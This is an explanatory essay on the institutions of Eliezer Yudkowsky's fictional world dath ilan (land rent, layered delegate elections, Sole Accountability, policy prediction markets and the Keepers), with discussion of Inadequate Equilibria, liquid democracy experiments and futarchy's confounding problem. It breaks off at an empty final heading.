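# The institutions of dath ilan: government, prediction markets and the Keepers in Eliezer Yudkowsky's fiction

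## Dath ilan and the failures on Earth it answers

Dath ilan is a fictional parallel Earth whose people have about our level of technology but coordinate much better than we do. Its inventor, Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979), is an American AI researcher and writer on decision theory. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the web forum LessWrong. According to the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, his work influenced the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

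Since 2014 Yudkowsky has used dath ilan to describe the institutions he thinks a sensible society would have. They include an unusual system of property and taxes, an elected world government, betting markets that forecast the effects of policies, and a secretive order of expert reasoners. He has also written a nonfiction book on why Earth's institutions fail, which makes the fiction much easier to follow.

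### The versions of dath ilan

In "My April Fools Day Confession", a blog post of April 1, 2014, Yudkowsky claimed that he came from dath ilan and had found himself in the body of an Earth man called Eliezer Yudkowsky. He said that he was nobody special there, and that the ideas he was known for on Earth were things any dath ilani learned at school. He repeated the joke on April 1, 2021, in a question-and-answer session on Facebook, which Ben Pace republished on LessWrong.

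The stories that followed are "glowfic", fiction that two or more writers post in turn on a forum, each playing their own characters. The most detailed description of dath ilan is in planecrash, also called Project Lawful, which runs to about 1.8 million words. Yudkowsky wrote it under the name "Iarwain", with a co-author who signs as "lintamande". Its protagonist, a young dath ilani named Keltham, dies in a plane crash and wakes in Cheliax, a poor medieval country where the forces of Hell rule. He starts teaching the locals logic and probability, and readers learn how his home world works from his lectures and memories.

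Yudkowsky and Ravid acknowledge in *Dath Ilan*, the LessWrong wiki entry on the setting, that the backstory changed over time. The largest change is the new premise that the median person in dath ilan is Yudkowsky. Under this premise, an ordinary dath ilani child raised on Earth would read the standard theory of rational choice, find it inadequate and invent Yudkowsky's alternative unaided. In the original joke, the 2014 post, the man from dath ilan had only remembered his lessons. The later premise therefore shifts much of the credit from dath ilan's schools and customs to its people, and much of the argument about dath ilan depends on that difference.

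Dath ilan's one billion people live in a single worldwide society called Civilization. It has one world government, Governance, though cities keep their own local governments. The average dath ilani would score 143 on an Earth IQ test, a score that about one person in 500 reaches on Earth. Generations of subsidies for certain births raised the average to that level. According to Yudkowsky and Ravid, Civilization could match Earth's technology with so few people because of this intelligence and better coordination. Schools teach everyone probability and the mathematics of cooperation. Civilization also pays very large rewards to people who design lessons that let the average child grasp the game theory of cooperation at a younger age.

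Ordinary dath ilani know almost nothing about their own past because Civilization has hidden the old books and mothballed the old cities. This idea does not appear in the 2014 post. Yudkowsky and Ravid explain that the author wanted a dath ilani who lands in a badly run world to have little notion of what such a world is like, and to have to find out. This suits the plot of planecrash well, since Keltham at first has no idea what kind of government is looking after him.

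The device makes the institutions harder to judge. A historian of a real reform can ask who fought it, what it replaced and what went wrong in the first ten years, but dath ilan has no such record. Keltham reports that some cities tried other forms of government and that these broke down, but he doesn't describe what happened. Similarly, when people asked Yudkowsky in 2021 how dath ilan had solved some problem, he often replied that its people were good at economics, or good at coordinating, and so the problem had never come up.

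### Efficient, inexploitable, adequate

Yudkowsky diagnoses Earth's failures at length in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, published in November 2017. Its preface, reprinted in part in MIRI's *Announcing "Inadequate Equilibria"*, describes the subject as "a generalized notion of efficient markets". The aim is to guess where a society will succeed or fail at something most of its members want. The argument relies on three terms.

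A price is *efficient*, relative to some person, if that person cannot predict its average future change. Suppose a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying the same. The expected change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 0. The price may well change, but the owner has no reason to buy or sell.

A market is *inexploitable* if nobody can profit from knowing that its prices are wrong, even when the errors are predictable. Yudkowsky imagines a town with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 buyers who believe that prices only go up, and 10,000 shrewd investors who expect a crash. In a stock market, the investors would sell short, which means borrowing an asset, selling it and buying it back later for less, and their selling would push the price down. Nobody can do this with a stranger's house. The buyers therefore bid against each other until half of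 them give up, which leaves the houses overpriced, and the investors can only decline to buy.

*Adequacy* extends the idea to things that have no market price. Part of a society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000, for example, if it leaves no known opportunity of that kind unused. An inadequate equilibrium is a stable state in which large, known benefits go unclaimed because nobody in a position to claim them has the incentive or the power. Yudkowsky's example is his wife's winter depression, which had not responded to the usual half hour a day in front of a bright lamp. He searched for studies of much stronger light and found none, so he hung more than a hundred LED bulbs around the apartment, and he reports that they mostly cured her. One patient proves little about the treatment, but his point is that he was not surprised to find the obvious experiment missing.

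Such gaps can last when two groups have the wrong aims, because a lone altruist in the right post can overcome one fault of this kind but usually not two. In a toy version of academic research, researchers want citations, funders want prestige, and some project would save many lives but bring neither. If only the researchers had the wrong aim, a single altruistic researcher could find a willing funder and do the work. When both groups have the wrong aim, an altruistic researcher can't find funding, and an altruistic funder can't find anyone to hire.

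The book's opening example, the Bank of Japan, has held up less well than some of its other evidence. Yudkowsky says the bank created too little money for years and cost the country trillions of dollars. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, disputes the claim that Japanese growth picked up once the bank changed course, and argues that this mistake undermines a key point of the book. The example matters more to Yudkowsky's confidence that a well-read outsider can tell when the experts are failing than to the book's definitions, which do not depend on it.

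### Three sources of failure

Yudkowsky groups the causes of inadequacy under three headings, though he admits the grouping is somewhat arbitrary. He works through them in a dialogue between Cecie, a cynical economist; Simplicio, a student who blames everything on fools and villains; and a Visitor from a better world. Much like dath ilan, the Visitor's world has policy prediction markets and trusted leaders known as Serious People.

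Some failures arise because decision-makers do not gain from making the right decision. A hospital manager who prevents a hundred deaths may earn nothing for it.

Others arise because *knowledge cannot reach the people who decide*. Yudkowsky explains this with the "lemons problem" from economics. The owner of a good used car worth $10,000 cannot prove that it is good, so buyers offer $8,000 to cover the risk of getting a lemon. Some owners of good cars then refuse to sell, the share of lemons rises, and offers fall again. Raising a public alarm has a similar problem, because someone reporting a real emergency sounds just like the people reporting imaginary ones.

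Yudkowsky thinks the most important failures occur in systems that no single actor can change. The technical term is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. His example is the classified-ads site Craigslist and an imaginary rival, Danslist, that would serve everybody better. The numbers below are illustrative, and each cell gives the buyer's payoff first and the seller's second.

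| | Seller uses Craigslist | Seller uses Danslist |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer uses Craigslist** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Buyer uses Danslist** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both use Craigslist, a buyer who moves alone drops from 2 to 0, and so does a seller. Craigslist is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Danslist is one too, and both sides prefer it, yet neither can get there alone. (In the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma the outcome that both players prefer is itself unstable, since each gains by cheating. Here the better state would hold perfectly well if anyone could reach it.)

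Let *p* be the buyer's estimate of the chance that the seller will move. In the table, moving earns the buyer 3*p* on average and staying earns 2(1 − *p*), so the buyer should move only if *p* is above 0.4. Changing people's beliefs about what others will do can therefore be enough to let them escape. The Visitor similarly says that a coordinated move requires an institution that people trust and know others trust. His world uses conditional pledges, in which each person promises to act only if enough others promise too. Economists call these assurance contracts, and the Visitor is puzzled that Earth uses them mainly to pay for video games.

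### The infants' feeding formula

The book's main example shows all three failures. About a thousand American infants a year are born with short bowel syndrome, and hospitals have to feed them through a vein. Roughly two-thirds develop liver disease associated with the feeding. The early formula matched breast milk's proportions of protein, carbohydrate and fat, and its fat came from soybean oil. But there are different kinds of fat, and the body needs an omega-3 fat called DHA. Fish oil contains DHA, while soybean oil contains only a precursor that the body converts slowly, along with plentiful omega-6 fats that compete for the same conversion.

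Yudkowsky cites a trial in which 42 infants who already had liver damage were given a fish-oil formula. Three died and one needed a liver transplant, a combined rate of 9%. Of 49 comparable infants on soybean oil, twelve died and six needed transplants, a rate of 37%. In 2012 only one American hospital, in Boston, could provide the fish-oil formula, and the law forbade its sale across state lines. By 2016 a doctor could apply for a special permit to give it to a child whose liver was already failing.

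The Visitor asks why people do not simply stop. Cecie's answer goes from one person to the next:

1. A doctor who uses a formula without the approval of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, will lose the job, and a hospital that keeps such a doctor risks a lawsuit.
2. A large trial might persuade everybody, but a scientist who ran one would be confirming somebody else's discovery, and the prestigious journals reward discoveries.
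3. An editor who insisted on confirmation would lose the most exciting papers to rival journals. A university that ignored the journals' prestige would end up hiring weaker candidates.
4. Parents who learn the facts cannot make strangers believe them.
5. Voters could in principle elect someone to change the law. In Yudkowsky's *Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)* (2017), the chapter that finishes the case, Cecie explains that where the candidate with the most votes simply wins, a vote for an outsider is wasted unless many others vote the same way. Politicians also avoid any subject that journalists would treat as a blunder.

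The doctor and the scientist would lose by doing the right thing, and the parents have knowledge they cannot pass on. The journals and elections have the same problem as Craigslist, but with more players.

The FDA approved the fish-oil product, Omegaven, in July 2018 for children with this liver disease, which supports the core of Yudkowsky's account. But the agency says on the label that nobody has shown that Omegaven prevents the disease, or that the balance of omega-6 and omega-3 fats explains the results. The doctors in the trial also did not assign infants to the two oils at random. Fish oil looks like a good treatment for infants who are already ill, but Yudkowsky's explanation of exactly why soybean oil harmed them, though plausible, is unproven.

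The political half of the case is weaker. Europe, which also has journalists, parties and prestigious journals, had approved Omegaven earlier, as Simplicio's objections in *Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)* bring out. Cecie replies that different systems fail in different places. That may be so, but then this failure is better evidence about one regulator than about a whole civilization. Yudkowsky also infers that nobody on Earth with the necessary understanding and drive thought helping these infants was the most important thing to work on. That is hard to reconcile with the career of Kathleen Gura, the pharmacist who did most to get Omegaven approved.

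An older example of his fits the theory better. Infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors run into large veins, killed some 60,000 American patients a year, although a five-item checklist could cut the infections by half or more. Infections eventually fell by 43% while the checklist was only partly in use. One probable cause is that the Affordable Care Act had tied hospitals' federal payments to reducing infections, so decision-makers now stood to gain from doing so.

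### From the failures to the institutions

Simplicio's view, that people are simply too foolish, does not get its own category. Yudkowsky treats biased thinking as a case of blocked knowledge, through what he calls "a clever sleight-of-hand". He reasons that if somebody can see the bias, the trouble must be that the deciders cannot tell whom to believe. Yudkowsky thus mostly blames structure rather than people. Dath ilan differs from Earth in both, so it is a poor test of the book's thesis. Very clever people inside Earth's structures might only compete harder for citations and votes, or they might all see that they are stuck in a bad equilibrium and agree on a date to move.

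Still, each of dath ilan's institutions makes sense as an answer to one or more of the three failures. Prediction markets pay people to share what they know with decision-makers. Sole Accountability, the rule that each decision has one named person who answers for it, gives that person a stake in the result. The birth subsidies pay parents for a benefit that goes mostly to others. The Keepers, an order with extreme training in reasoning, can vouch for knowledge that Civilization considers too dangerous to publish. The conditional pledges address systems that nobody can change alone, as does a yearly festival at which the whole population practises overthrowing the government.

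## Property, taxes and elected government

In planecrash, Keltham explains dath ilan's government through an exercise that adults and older children gave him when he was small. He had to imagine people who have kept all their knowledge but have not yet organised anything, and work out what arrangements they would agree on. They may be standing among machines that take several people to run, or wandering over an empty plain. Keltham assumes that they all understand decision theory and the logic of cooperation, because the exercise isn't about what government stupid people would invent. His argument therefore starts from a population like dath ilan's, and doesn't by itself show whether the same institutions would suit a different one.

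### Why everyone has a claim on the land

In Keltham's account, someone on the plain thinks of sowing a field but sees no point if others will eat the crop. The group could farm together, with guards for the fields and monitors to reward hard work, but Keltham finds this both too crude and too complicated. He thinks it is simpler for everyone to act as though the crop carried an invisible tag pointing to its grower, and he describes property as just this shared pretence. People then soon want to transfer tags to one another, promise part of a future harvest, and make both sides of a trade take effect at once. They do the last of these with a contract, and a corporation is a contract that lasts.

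The trouble starts when land runs short. If working a field makes it yours, people who see the shortage coming will rush to plough shallow furrows in every field they can reach. Slower people and children born later will get nothing, so they have no obvious reason to respect other people's tags.

The young Keltham had no patience with this question, which sounded to him like an excuse for storming his farm. An adult known as a Watcher changed his mind with an extreme case in which one woman, Elzbeth, owns all the land in the world. Everybody else has to work it on her terms, perhaps handing over half of what they grow. The tags are consistent, but nobody except Elzbeth has any reason to honour them. Keltham replied that she might have started with an equal share and gained the rest through clever, voluntary trades. The Watcher answered that children born afterwards had made none of those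 trades and would still get nothing for honouring the tags. Keltham eventually conceded that a fair system needs something in addition to voluntary exchange.

Charging a one-off price for each new plot and sharing out the proceeds would work only until the plots ran out. So people in dath ilan rent land instead. They bid for leases, often long ones, and pay what the bare land would fetch with nothing built or grown on it. If a field would rent for $1,000 a year bare and $1,500 once drained, the farmer who drains it still pays $1,000 and keeps the benefit of the other $500. Everyone acquires a share in the total rent at birth. (The American economist Henry George made a similar proposal famous in 1879.)

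The Elzbeth case shows that landless people need some payoff for cooperating, but not how large it should be. If their only alternative were starvation, Elzbeth could secure their cooperation by offering them little. The argument that they should get a *fair* share seems to depend on Keltham's opening assumption that these people know how to refuse a bad bargain together.

### What the rent pays for

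When Keltham learned that he owned a share of the world's land rent, he demanded the accumulated money, but Governance had already spent it. The rent pays for elections, oversight of the police, and subsidies for the policy prediction markets. It also pays for emergency teams on constant standby to put the dead into cryosuspension, the freezing that dath ilani hope to reverse one day.

Another large expense is the Quiet Cities, which are for the 5% of people who cannot be happy in Civilization. Governance believes that these people are injured by what Civilization has chosen to become and therefore have a claim on it. Anyone might turn out to need a Quiet City, though most people never will, so Governance records the cost as an insurance policy that everybody holds from birth.

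Keltham objected that he had never agreed to any of this and would rather buy police protection on the market. The Watcher replied that police have weapons, and that a local force might decide to make children work for their food or stop residents from hiring a rival. Keltham's neighbourhood already contracted with a police agency, which his parents paid for through their rent, but Governance had to watch over the agency. Keltham then asked to see the accounts. He read 22 pages of Governance's illustrated children's version before leaving to play, which put him in the 97th percentile for his age.

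Together these services use up all the land rent and Governance's other income, so nobody receives a payment. Some philanthropists give extra. People who dislike how Governance spends their share are protected mainly by the fact that it decides rather little. Keltham distinguishes a Private Sphere, where people choose for themselves whom to cooperate with, from a Public Shell of rules that hold everywhere. The shell covers the property system, the right to cryosuspension and a ban on forcing children into unpaid labour. An experimental city may abolish private property inside its borders, and outsiders will treat everything there as belonging to the city. However, it must teach its children Baseline, the common language, though Keltham admits that many people dispute that rule.

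### Taxes and movable houses

Dath ilan has no income tax. It taxes land, marketing and status goods, which people buy partly to outrank others. Economists usually defend taxes on status goods by pointing out that if everybody buys a grander watch, nobody's rank improves. This contest is a small example of the third failure, a system that no one person can change.

Yudkowsky argued for taxing land in *Movable Housing for Scalable Cities* (2016), a nonfiction essay about designing new cities. A tax on land can't reduce the amount of land, whereas a tax on wages discourages work, and somebody collects the rent whether or not land is taxed. He was paying $2,500 a month for a two-bedroom apartment in Berkeley, most of it for the location. He estimated that this land rent probably exceeded his state and federal income taxes, so he was in effect paying two large taxes when one might be enough.

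The essay's main proposal also appears in dath ilan. Factories would build houses that plug into standard foundations, and a vehicle could carry a house from one foundation to another. Friends could move their houses to a cluster of empty foundations and become neighbors. Because the house would be separate from the foundation, it would be obvious which part of the rent was for land. Residents could also leave more easily. Yudkowsky suspects that poverty has survived a hundredfold rise in productivity partly because many small powers, such as local police forces funded by fines, can each take a little more from people who can't easily go elsewhere. Treating people worse would be less profitable if it drove out 20% of them rather than 2%.

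Readers of the essay objected that removal firms already move people's belongings fairly cheaply, and that the tall apartment buildings dense cities need can't go on a truck. American trailer parks already separate the home from the plot, and mostly poor people live in them. These are good reasons to doubt the engineering, but they don't affect the case for taxing land. *Movable Housing for Scalable Cities* itself raises the possibility that a government that owned all the foundations could abuse its position, especially if no other city competed with it. This is a more serious difficulty for dath ilan, because moving house can protect people from a bad city but not from Governance, which covers the whole world. Elections and the threat of revolt have to provide that protection.

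### From the voter to the Nine

Some of dath ilan's cities have tried direct democracy, and some have tried ordinary elections. According to Keltham, both can work with fifty people but not with ten thousand. Voters don't have time to study every question or to judge the strangers who ask for their vote, and the experts they turn to are strangers too. He thinks each voter should be able to talk to the person who holds their vote and get an answer, and that the same must be true at every layer above.

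Everyone aged thirteen or over can vote, as can younger children who pass certain tests. The numbers of Delegates and Electors in the table are rough because they come from dividing the whole population of one billion by the size of each following, which treats every child as a voter.

| Layer | Votes behind each member | Number of members |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates | 50 to 200 | 5 to 20 million |
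| Electors | 4,000 to 25,000 | 40,000 to 250,000 |
| Representatives | 300,000 to 3,000,000 | about 1,000 |
| Legislators | the nine highest totals | 9 |

Each politician thus answers directly to about a hundred people. Multiplying by a hundred at each of four steps gives each Legislator a hundred million voters, so nine Legislators represent nearly the whole planet. Another of Yudkowsky's stories has 324 Representatives instead of a thousand. Each would represent roughly three million people, at the top of the lecture's range, so the design would work in much the same way.

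Most Delegates are part-timers with an interest in politics. They talk with their voters in a forum that all those voters can read, which makes it hard for a Delegate to tell different voters different things. Electors are well-paid professionals.

In dath ilan, a parent who found out that the hospital formula was harming infants like hers would tell her Delegate, who has time to look into it and can discuss it at length with an Elector. The Elector could take it to a Representative, and the Representative to one of the Nine, who can have the rule changed. If the Delegate dismissed her concern, she could withdraw her vote that day.

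This channel probably suits common complaints better than rare ones. Keltham says that an Elector is likely to hear of something when many voters tell their Delegates the same thing. At the American rate, a billion people would have about three thousand such infants a year, spread among perhaps a hundred thousand Electors, so most Electors would never hear of one. The parent would have to convince her Delegate by evidence alone, because few other voters would have the same complaint.

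Several further rules each guard against a particular danger:

- **The three-name list.** A voter names three people in order. If the first has too few votes to qualify, the vote passes to the second, and moves back up if the first choice later qualifies. This removes the fear of wasting a vote on a newcomer, which Cecie blamed for keeping outsiders out of American politics.
- **The 60-day delay.** Voters can strike a name off at once, but need 60 days to add one or change the order. An angry voter can leave immediately, while a brilliant demagogue cannot take over the government in a day. The delay also makes it harder to bully a Delegate over a single vote.
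- **Limits on concentrated votes.** Beyond 200 votes, each further vote adds less to a Delegate's influence. The same happens to a Legislator with more than twice the voting power of the median Legislator.
- **The ban on climbing.** A Delegate can never become an Elector, an Elector can never become a Representative, and a Representative can never become a Legislator. Otherwise the people above could reward obedience with promotion, and politicians would come to serve them instead of the voters below. Skipping a layer is allowed, and dath ilani expect candidates for high office to have done something impressive outside politics.

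### Delegated voting on Earth

Earth has no elections quite like these, but some organisations have used a similar, looser system called liquid democracy. Members vote on each question themselves or give their vote to someone else, who may pass it on again. The system has no fixed layers and usually no limit on how many votes one person can collect.

Germany's Pirate Party adopted a platform of this kind, LiquidFeedback, in 2010. One linguistics professor received so many delegated votes that his "vote was like a decree," in the words of *Der Spiegel*, quoted in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern et al., 2021). *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis et al., 2015) analysed the platform's complete records from August 2010 to November 2013, which covered 13,836 registered users, 14,964 delegations and nearly half a million votes. Most users received no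 delegations and a few received a great many, and this inequality grew over time. Before delegating, users had agreed with their future delegate in 61% of votes, compared with 51% for two users picked at random, so similar voting does not fully explain whom they chose.

The powerful users did less with their position than critics feared. When Kling and colleagues removed all the delegated votes, 84.9% of the results stayed the same. Users who could have decided a vote alone reversed the result only about a third of the time. This is mildly reassuring, but removing the delegated votes assumes that everyone who delegated would otherwise not have voted. The party also used the platform to survey its members' opinions, which had lower stakes than making law. Many users became inactive after a dispute over whether the system was democratic.

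Voting power has become similarly concentrated where money is involved. In *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), Hall and Miyazaki studied 18 online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. The data covered more than 250,000 voters, according to PolicyEd, a policy-education site. They found delegation "somewhat lumpy", with some delegates gaining considerable power.

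Yudkowsky's limits are a sensible way to stop one politician from holding far more votes than the others, and they have some theoretical support. Halpern and colleagues describe an earlier proof that, under certain assumptions, a strict enough cap on delegations keeps delegated voting from doing worse than direct voting in large groups. They also argue that a cap may be unnecessary if voters choose freely among everyone, with only a slight preference for the competent. But dath ilan combines the capped votes again at the next layer, so nine people still cast the final votes.

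The three-name list has more direct support. In *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, Li and Pournaras (2026) used real voting data to simulate what happens when popular delegates drop out. Combining ranked backup delegates with a personal ballot in reserve and secrecy while people choose cut the share of lost votes from 26% to 3%. Dath ilan has only the backups, so it might not do as well.

*Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments on whether delegating votes leads to better decisions. In the first, 300 people, mostly students, each received a hint and had to guess which of two boxes held a prize. The experts' hints were right 70% of the time, and everyone else's between 50% and 70%. In a group of five with one expert, the best plan is for non-experts to delegate only when their own hint is little better than a coin toss, which happens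 about a fifth of the time. The group then chooses correctly 73.1% of the time, against 71.7% if all five vote. If all four non-experts delegate, the expert decides alone and the figure falls to 70%, because the group loses four weak but independent hints.

Participants delegated two to three and a half times as often as they should have. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so Mooers and colleagues resampled the data 100,000 times and compared the cases in which delegation and plain majority voting gave different answers. Majority voting did better in 70% of the simulated runs for groups of five and 67% for groups of fifteen. In the second experiment, 550 people recruited online watched 300 moving dots for one second and judged whether some were drifting left or right. Majority voting beat delegation in 87% to 97% of the runs, depending on group size.

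*Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) tested groups whose members knew one another, which is closer to how dath ilani choose a Delegate. Mooers and colleagues report that the results were encouraging about whom people chose and how little power became concentrated, but that the groups did not answer significantly more questions correctly than they would have by majority vote.

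Everybody in dath ilan delegates, which resembles the worst case in the box experiment, but these experiments concern questions with a right answer. Dath ilani voters and Legislators mainly decide which outcomes they want, and policy prediction markets forecast which policy will produce them. The evidence is therefore a good argument for keeping factual questions away from the legislature, and doing so makes the elections depend heavily on whether the markets work.

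### One name for every decision

The Nine Legislators appoint the Chief Executive, certain other senior officials and the five judges of the highest court. They also pass the regulations that apply worldwide. A Legislator must read each regulation aloud and so accept responsibility for it. When that Legislator retires, the regulation lapses unless another Legislator reads it aloud. This limits the total length of the regulations to what Legislators are willing to read, whereas laws on Earth tend to pile up because nobody has to do anything to keep an old one. Many Legislators add no regulations during their terms, and anyone who proposes a new one is expected to be ready to say which old ones should be removed.

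The executive branch follows the same principle, Sole Accountability. One person is responsible for each decision. Governance records that person's major actions, and a single manager reviews them. Keltham thinks founders of organisations often make the mistake of adding committees and rules because they worry that someone might decide badly, and then nobody can see who holds the power or whom to blame. Dath ilan prefers to state the result it wants and put one person in charge of getting it. An official who follows a prediction market's advice is still accountable for doing so, and should raise the alarm if the advice looks strange.

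A mostly admiring review of planecrash calls Sole Accountability dath ilan's central management principle and describes the political system as very coherent and unusually realistic about incentives. The reviewer does not test the principle, and considers Yudkowsky's philosophy closer to a worldview than to a tested scientific theory.

Sole Accountability might make an official even more cautious than a committee. Suppose that one named official had to approve the fish-oil formula. If the formula killed a child, everyone would know whom to blame, but if the official refused it and children went on dying of liver disease, people would blame the disease. Sole Accountability helps only if the official counts the harm from refusing as carefully as the harm from approving, which requires a trustworthy forecast of what would have happened otherwise.

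### Rehearsing the overthrow

Every year dath ilan holds the Oops It's Time To Overthrow The Government Festival. In some years the population practises defeating a corrupted military. In others the soldiers refuse to fire on civilians, and the population has to set up a working government by the end of the day without trusting the existing politicians or the computer network. Including the cost of these festivals, Civilization spends more on being able to defeat its own military than on the military itself. A Keeper can also stop the government from sacking or demoting the military's commander.

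Keltham reasons that a government can mistreat people only up to the point where removing it becomes worthwhile. Practicing the removal makes it cheaper, so a government can get away with less. Practice also helps people estimate the cost, which dath ilani put at about 5% of a year's GDP, or roughly twenty days' income for everyone. If a government wasted 1% of GDP a year more than its replacement would, then after five years the extra waste would equal the cost of a revolution. This standard is strict, but it assumes that people can tell in advance that the replacement will be better.

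The festival addresses the third failure in the same way as the conditional pledges. A lone rebel loses, so each person needs to believe that enough others will rise too, and everyone has seen their neighbours practise it every year. Keltham says that under a real tyranny people would wait for a conspicuous date, such as that of an eclipse, and all revolt together. One reader of planecrash asked why the tyrants wouldn't anticipate the date too. Another replied that few armies in history could hold down a whole population, and that soldiers often change sides, as they did in Russia in February 1917. That is a fair answer if the public is nearly unanimous. If the public is divided, making revolution easier is more dangerous, because a large minority that has just lost an election has had the same training as everyone else.

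## Prediction markets and the Keepers

Dath ilan leaves questions of fact to prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. When a contract that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow sells for 30 cents, traders as a group think the chance of rain is about 30%. Someone who knows better can make money by buying or selling, and their trades move the price toward their own estimate. Keltham says few sane dath ilani would question these prices much, even in their private thoughts.

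### Betting on a policy

Suppose officials are deciding whether to let hospitals use the fish-oil formula. They want as many of the affected infants as possible to survive two years without a transplant, so they open two markets. The prices here are invented.

| Market | Price | Result if the condition holds | Result if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival if hospitals may use fish oil | 88 cents | One cent per percentage point of survival | Full refund |
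| Survival if hospitals may not use it | 70 cents | One cent per percentage point of survival | Full refund |

Whatever the officials decide, one of the two conditions will fail, and the exchange will cancel every trade in the market for that condition. Traders in the first market therefore only need to think about what will happen if hospitals may use fish oil. The prices imply that permission would save 18 more infants in every hundred. If the officials permit fish oil and 91% of infants survive, someone who bought at 88 cents makes three cents on each contract.

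This helps the parent with a rare complaint, who might have had trouble getting it past her Delegate. She doesn't have to convince anybody that she is honest, because she can buy contracts and profit if she is right. Few people would normally study such an obscure disease to bet on it, which is one reason the markets need their subsidy.

Once the Legislators have chosen an outcome, one official has to define exactly what the market should predict, and another is accountable for either acting on its predictions or objecting to them.

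Keltham describes all the lower courts as prediction markets on the rulings of the highest court, the Court of Final Settlement. If contracts on a farmer winning a boundary dispute sell for 95 cents, the neighbour can see that he would almost certainly lose. Keltham does not explain how the court's five judges choose their cases, and they could hear only a tiny fraction of a billion people's disputes. If they took the cases people fought hardest to bring, the prices would forecast rulings on unusually stubborn disputes. The judges could avoid this by drawing cases at random and refunding the bets on all the others.

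### Hanson's futarchy

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) proposed a government of this kind and named it futarchy. He thanks Yudkowsky, among others, for comments. Hanson argues that democracies often adopt bad policies because what experts know never reaches the people who decide, and that betting markets are the best institution we have for collecting it. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, perhaps GDP adjusted for health, leisure and the environment. When a market clearly estimated that a proposal would raise this measure, the proposal would become law.

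Hanson adds several safeguards. For example, a proposer might pay a fee of $100,000 and receive ten times that amount if the proposal passed. A second market could veto a proposal if traders expected it to look harmful under the definition of welfare in force a year later, which would guard against mistakes in the current definition. He presents this as an engineer's design that deserves small trials, and does not say it is ready for a country to adopt.

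Dath ilan seems to use many narrower measures where futarchy uses one. It also leaves the final decision to a person, whereas Hanson's basic rule is automatic. Having a person decide makes the main problem with conditional markets harder to solve, even though it sounds like a sensible precaution.

### What a conditional price measures

A conditional price may reflect what the adoption of a policy would *reveal* as well as what the policy would cause. Suppose that fish oil does nothing. Hospitals are equally likely to be improving, in which case 90% of infants will survive, or stagnating, in which case 70% will. Officials know which is true and traders do not. For whatever reason, officials permit the formula 80% of the time when hospitals are improving and 20% of the time when they are not. Permission is then a sign of good hospitals, so the fair prices are

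- 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86 cents if officials permit fish oil, and
- 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 70 = 74 cents if they do not.

A useless treatment appears to save twelve infants in every hundred, although every trader has bet sensibly.

Anders_H described the general problem in a 2015 LessWrong post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, and the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight develops it in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025). In one of Dynomight's examples, Tesla's board uses a market to decide whether to fire Elon Musk. Traders might think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but also that the chair would fire Musk only if she had come to hate him, in which case she might harm the company in other ways. The share price conditional on his dismissal would then be low even though dismissing him would help.

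Letting the prices make the decision does not necessarily solve this. In another of Dynomight's examples, the operator of a market on two coins will flip whichever has the higher price when trading ends. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is the better choice, but a bet on coin B has an advantage because if traders learn before the decision that coin B always lands tails, the operator will choose coin A and refund the bet.

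Suppose trading is equally likely to end before or after the truth about coin B comes out. If it ends first, a contract on coin B is worth 59 cents. If the truth comes out first, the contract pays a dollar with probability 0.59 and otherwise returns its price, *p*. A fair price satisfies

*p* = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41*p*),

which gives about 74 cents. The operator may therefore flip the worse coin. The mistake costs only one percentage point here, but if coin B had just a 50% chance of being the good kind, its price would still be 67 cents.

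In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson agrees that these prices are misleading, but replies that the problem arises only when new information appears after traders set a price and before the decision. Officials can announce exactly when they will decide and let insiders trade beforehand. If they are unsure when to act, they can hold a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests rejecting about 5% of approved changes at random. This would improve estimates of what happens without a policy, at least if traders could bet specifically on the random rejections. He concedes that estimates for adopted policies could still be biased.

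Dynomight proves that if low prices cancel the bets, no adjustment to the payouts will always make traders bid their true beliefs. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, but would treat their prices like any other correlational statistics. Hanson's rules about timing seem good enough for many decisions that the price alone settles. But in dath ilan an official can overrule the price, so traders have to consider what that official might know. Hanson's remedy would be to have insiders trade, and the most important insiders in dath ilan are the Keepers.

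### The Keepers

An infohazard is true information that does harm when it spreads, such as a recipe for a plague. Keepers are trained to reason about such information and to know it without acting on it badly. Yudkowsky had already described a similar order, the shadarak, in his 2014 post. He said Earth would need two hundred years to develop their training tradition.

Keepers are bound by their oaths, and Governance hires them for posts that need someone who will keep a promise whatever the political consequences. One such Keeper protects the military's commander from dismissal or a pay cut. If the elected government ordered the army to crush all resistance, the commander could refuse and keep the job.

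Keltham admits that this arrangement has an obvious danger. Dath ilani believe in "talk-control", the ability to control people by talking to them, and a Keeper who meets the commander regularly could use it. He argues that any other arrangement would have the same weakness, and that a sinister conspiracy would surely use a hidden Keeper rather than one with an official title. This isn't very reassuring, since the title gives the Keeper a reason to meet the commander.

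Keepers may also trade in certain prediction markets, which are flagged so that everyone else knows Keepers may be trading there. Keltham remembers them betting against a plan to teach average children more computer science. The only harm they specified was that people would later vote that the plan had been a bad idea. He never learned why, but plans the Keepers bet against mostly don't go ahead.

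### The 97% price

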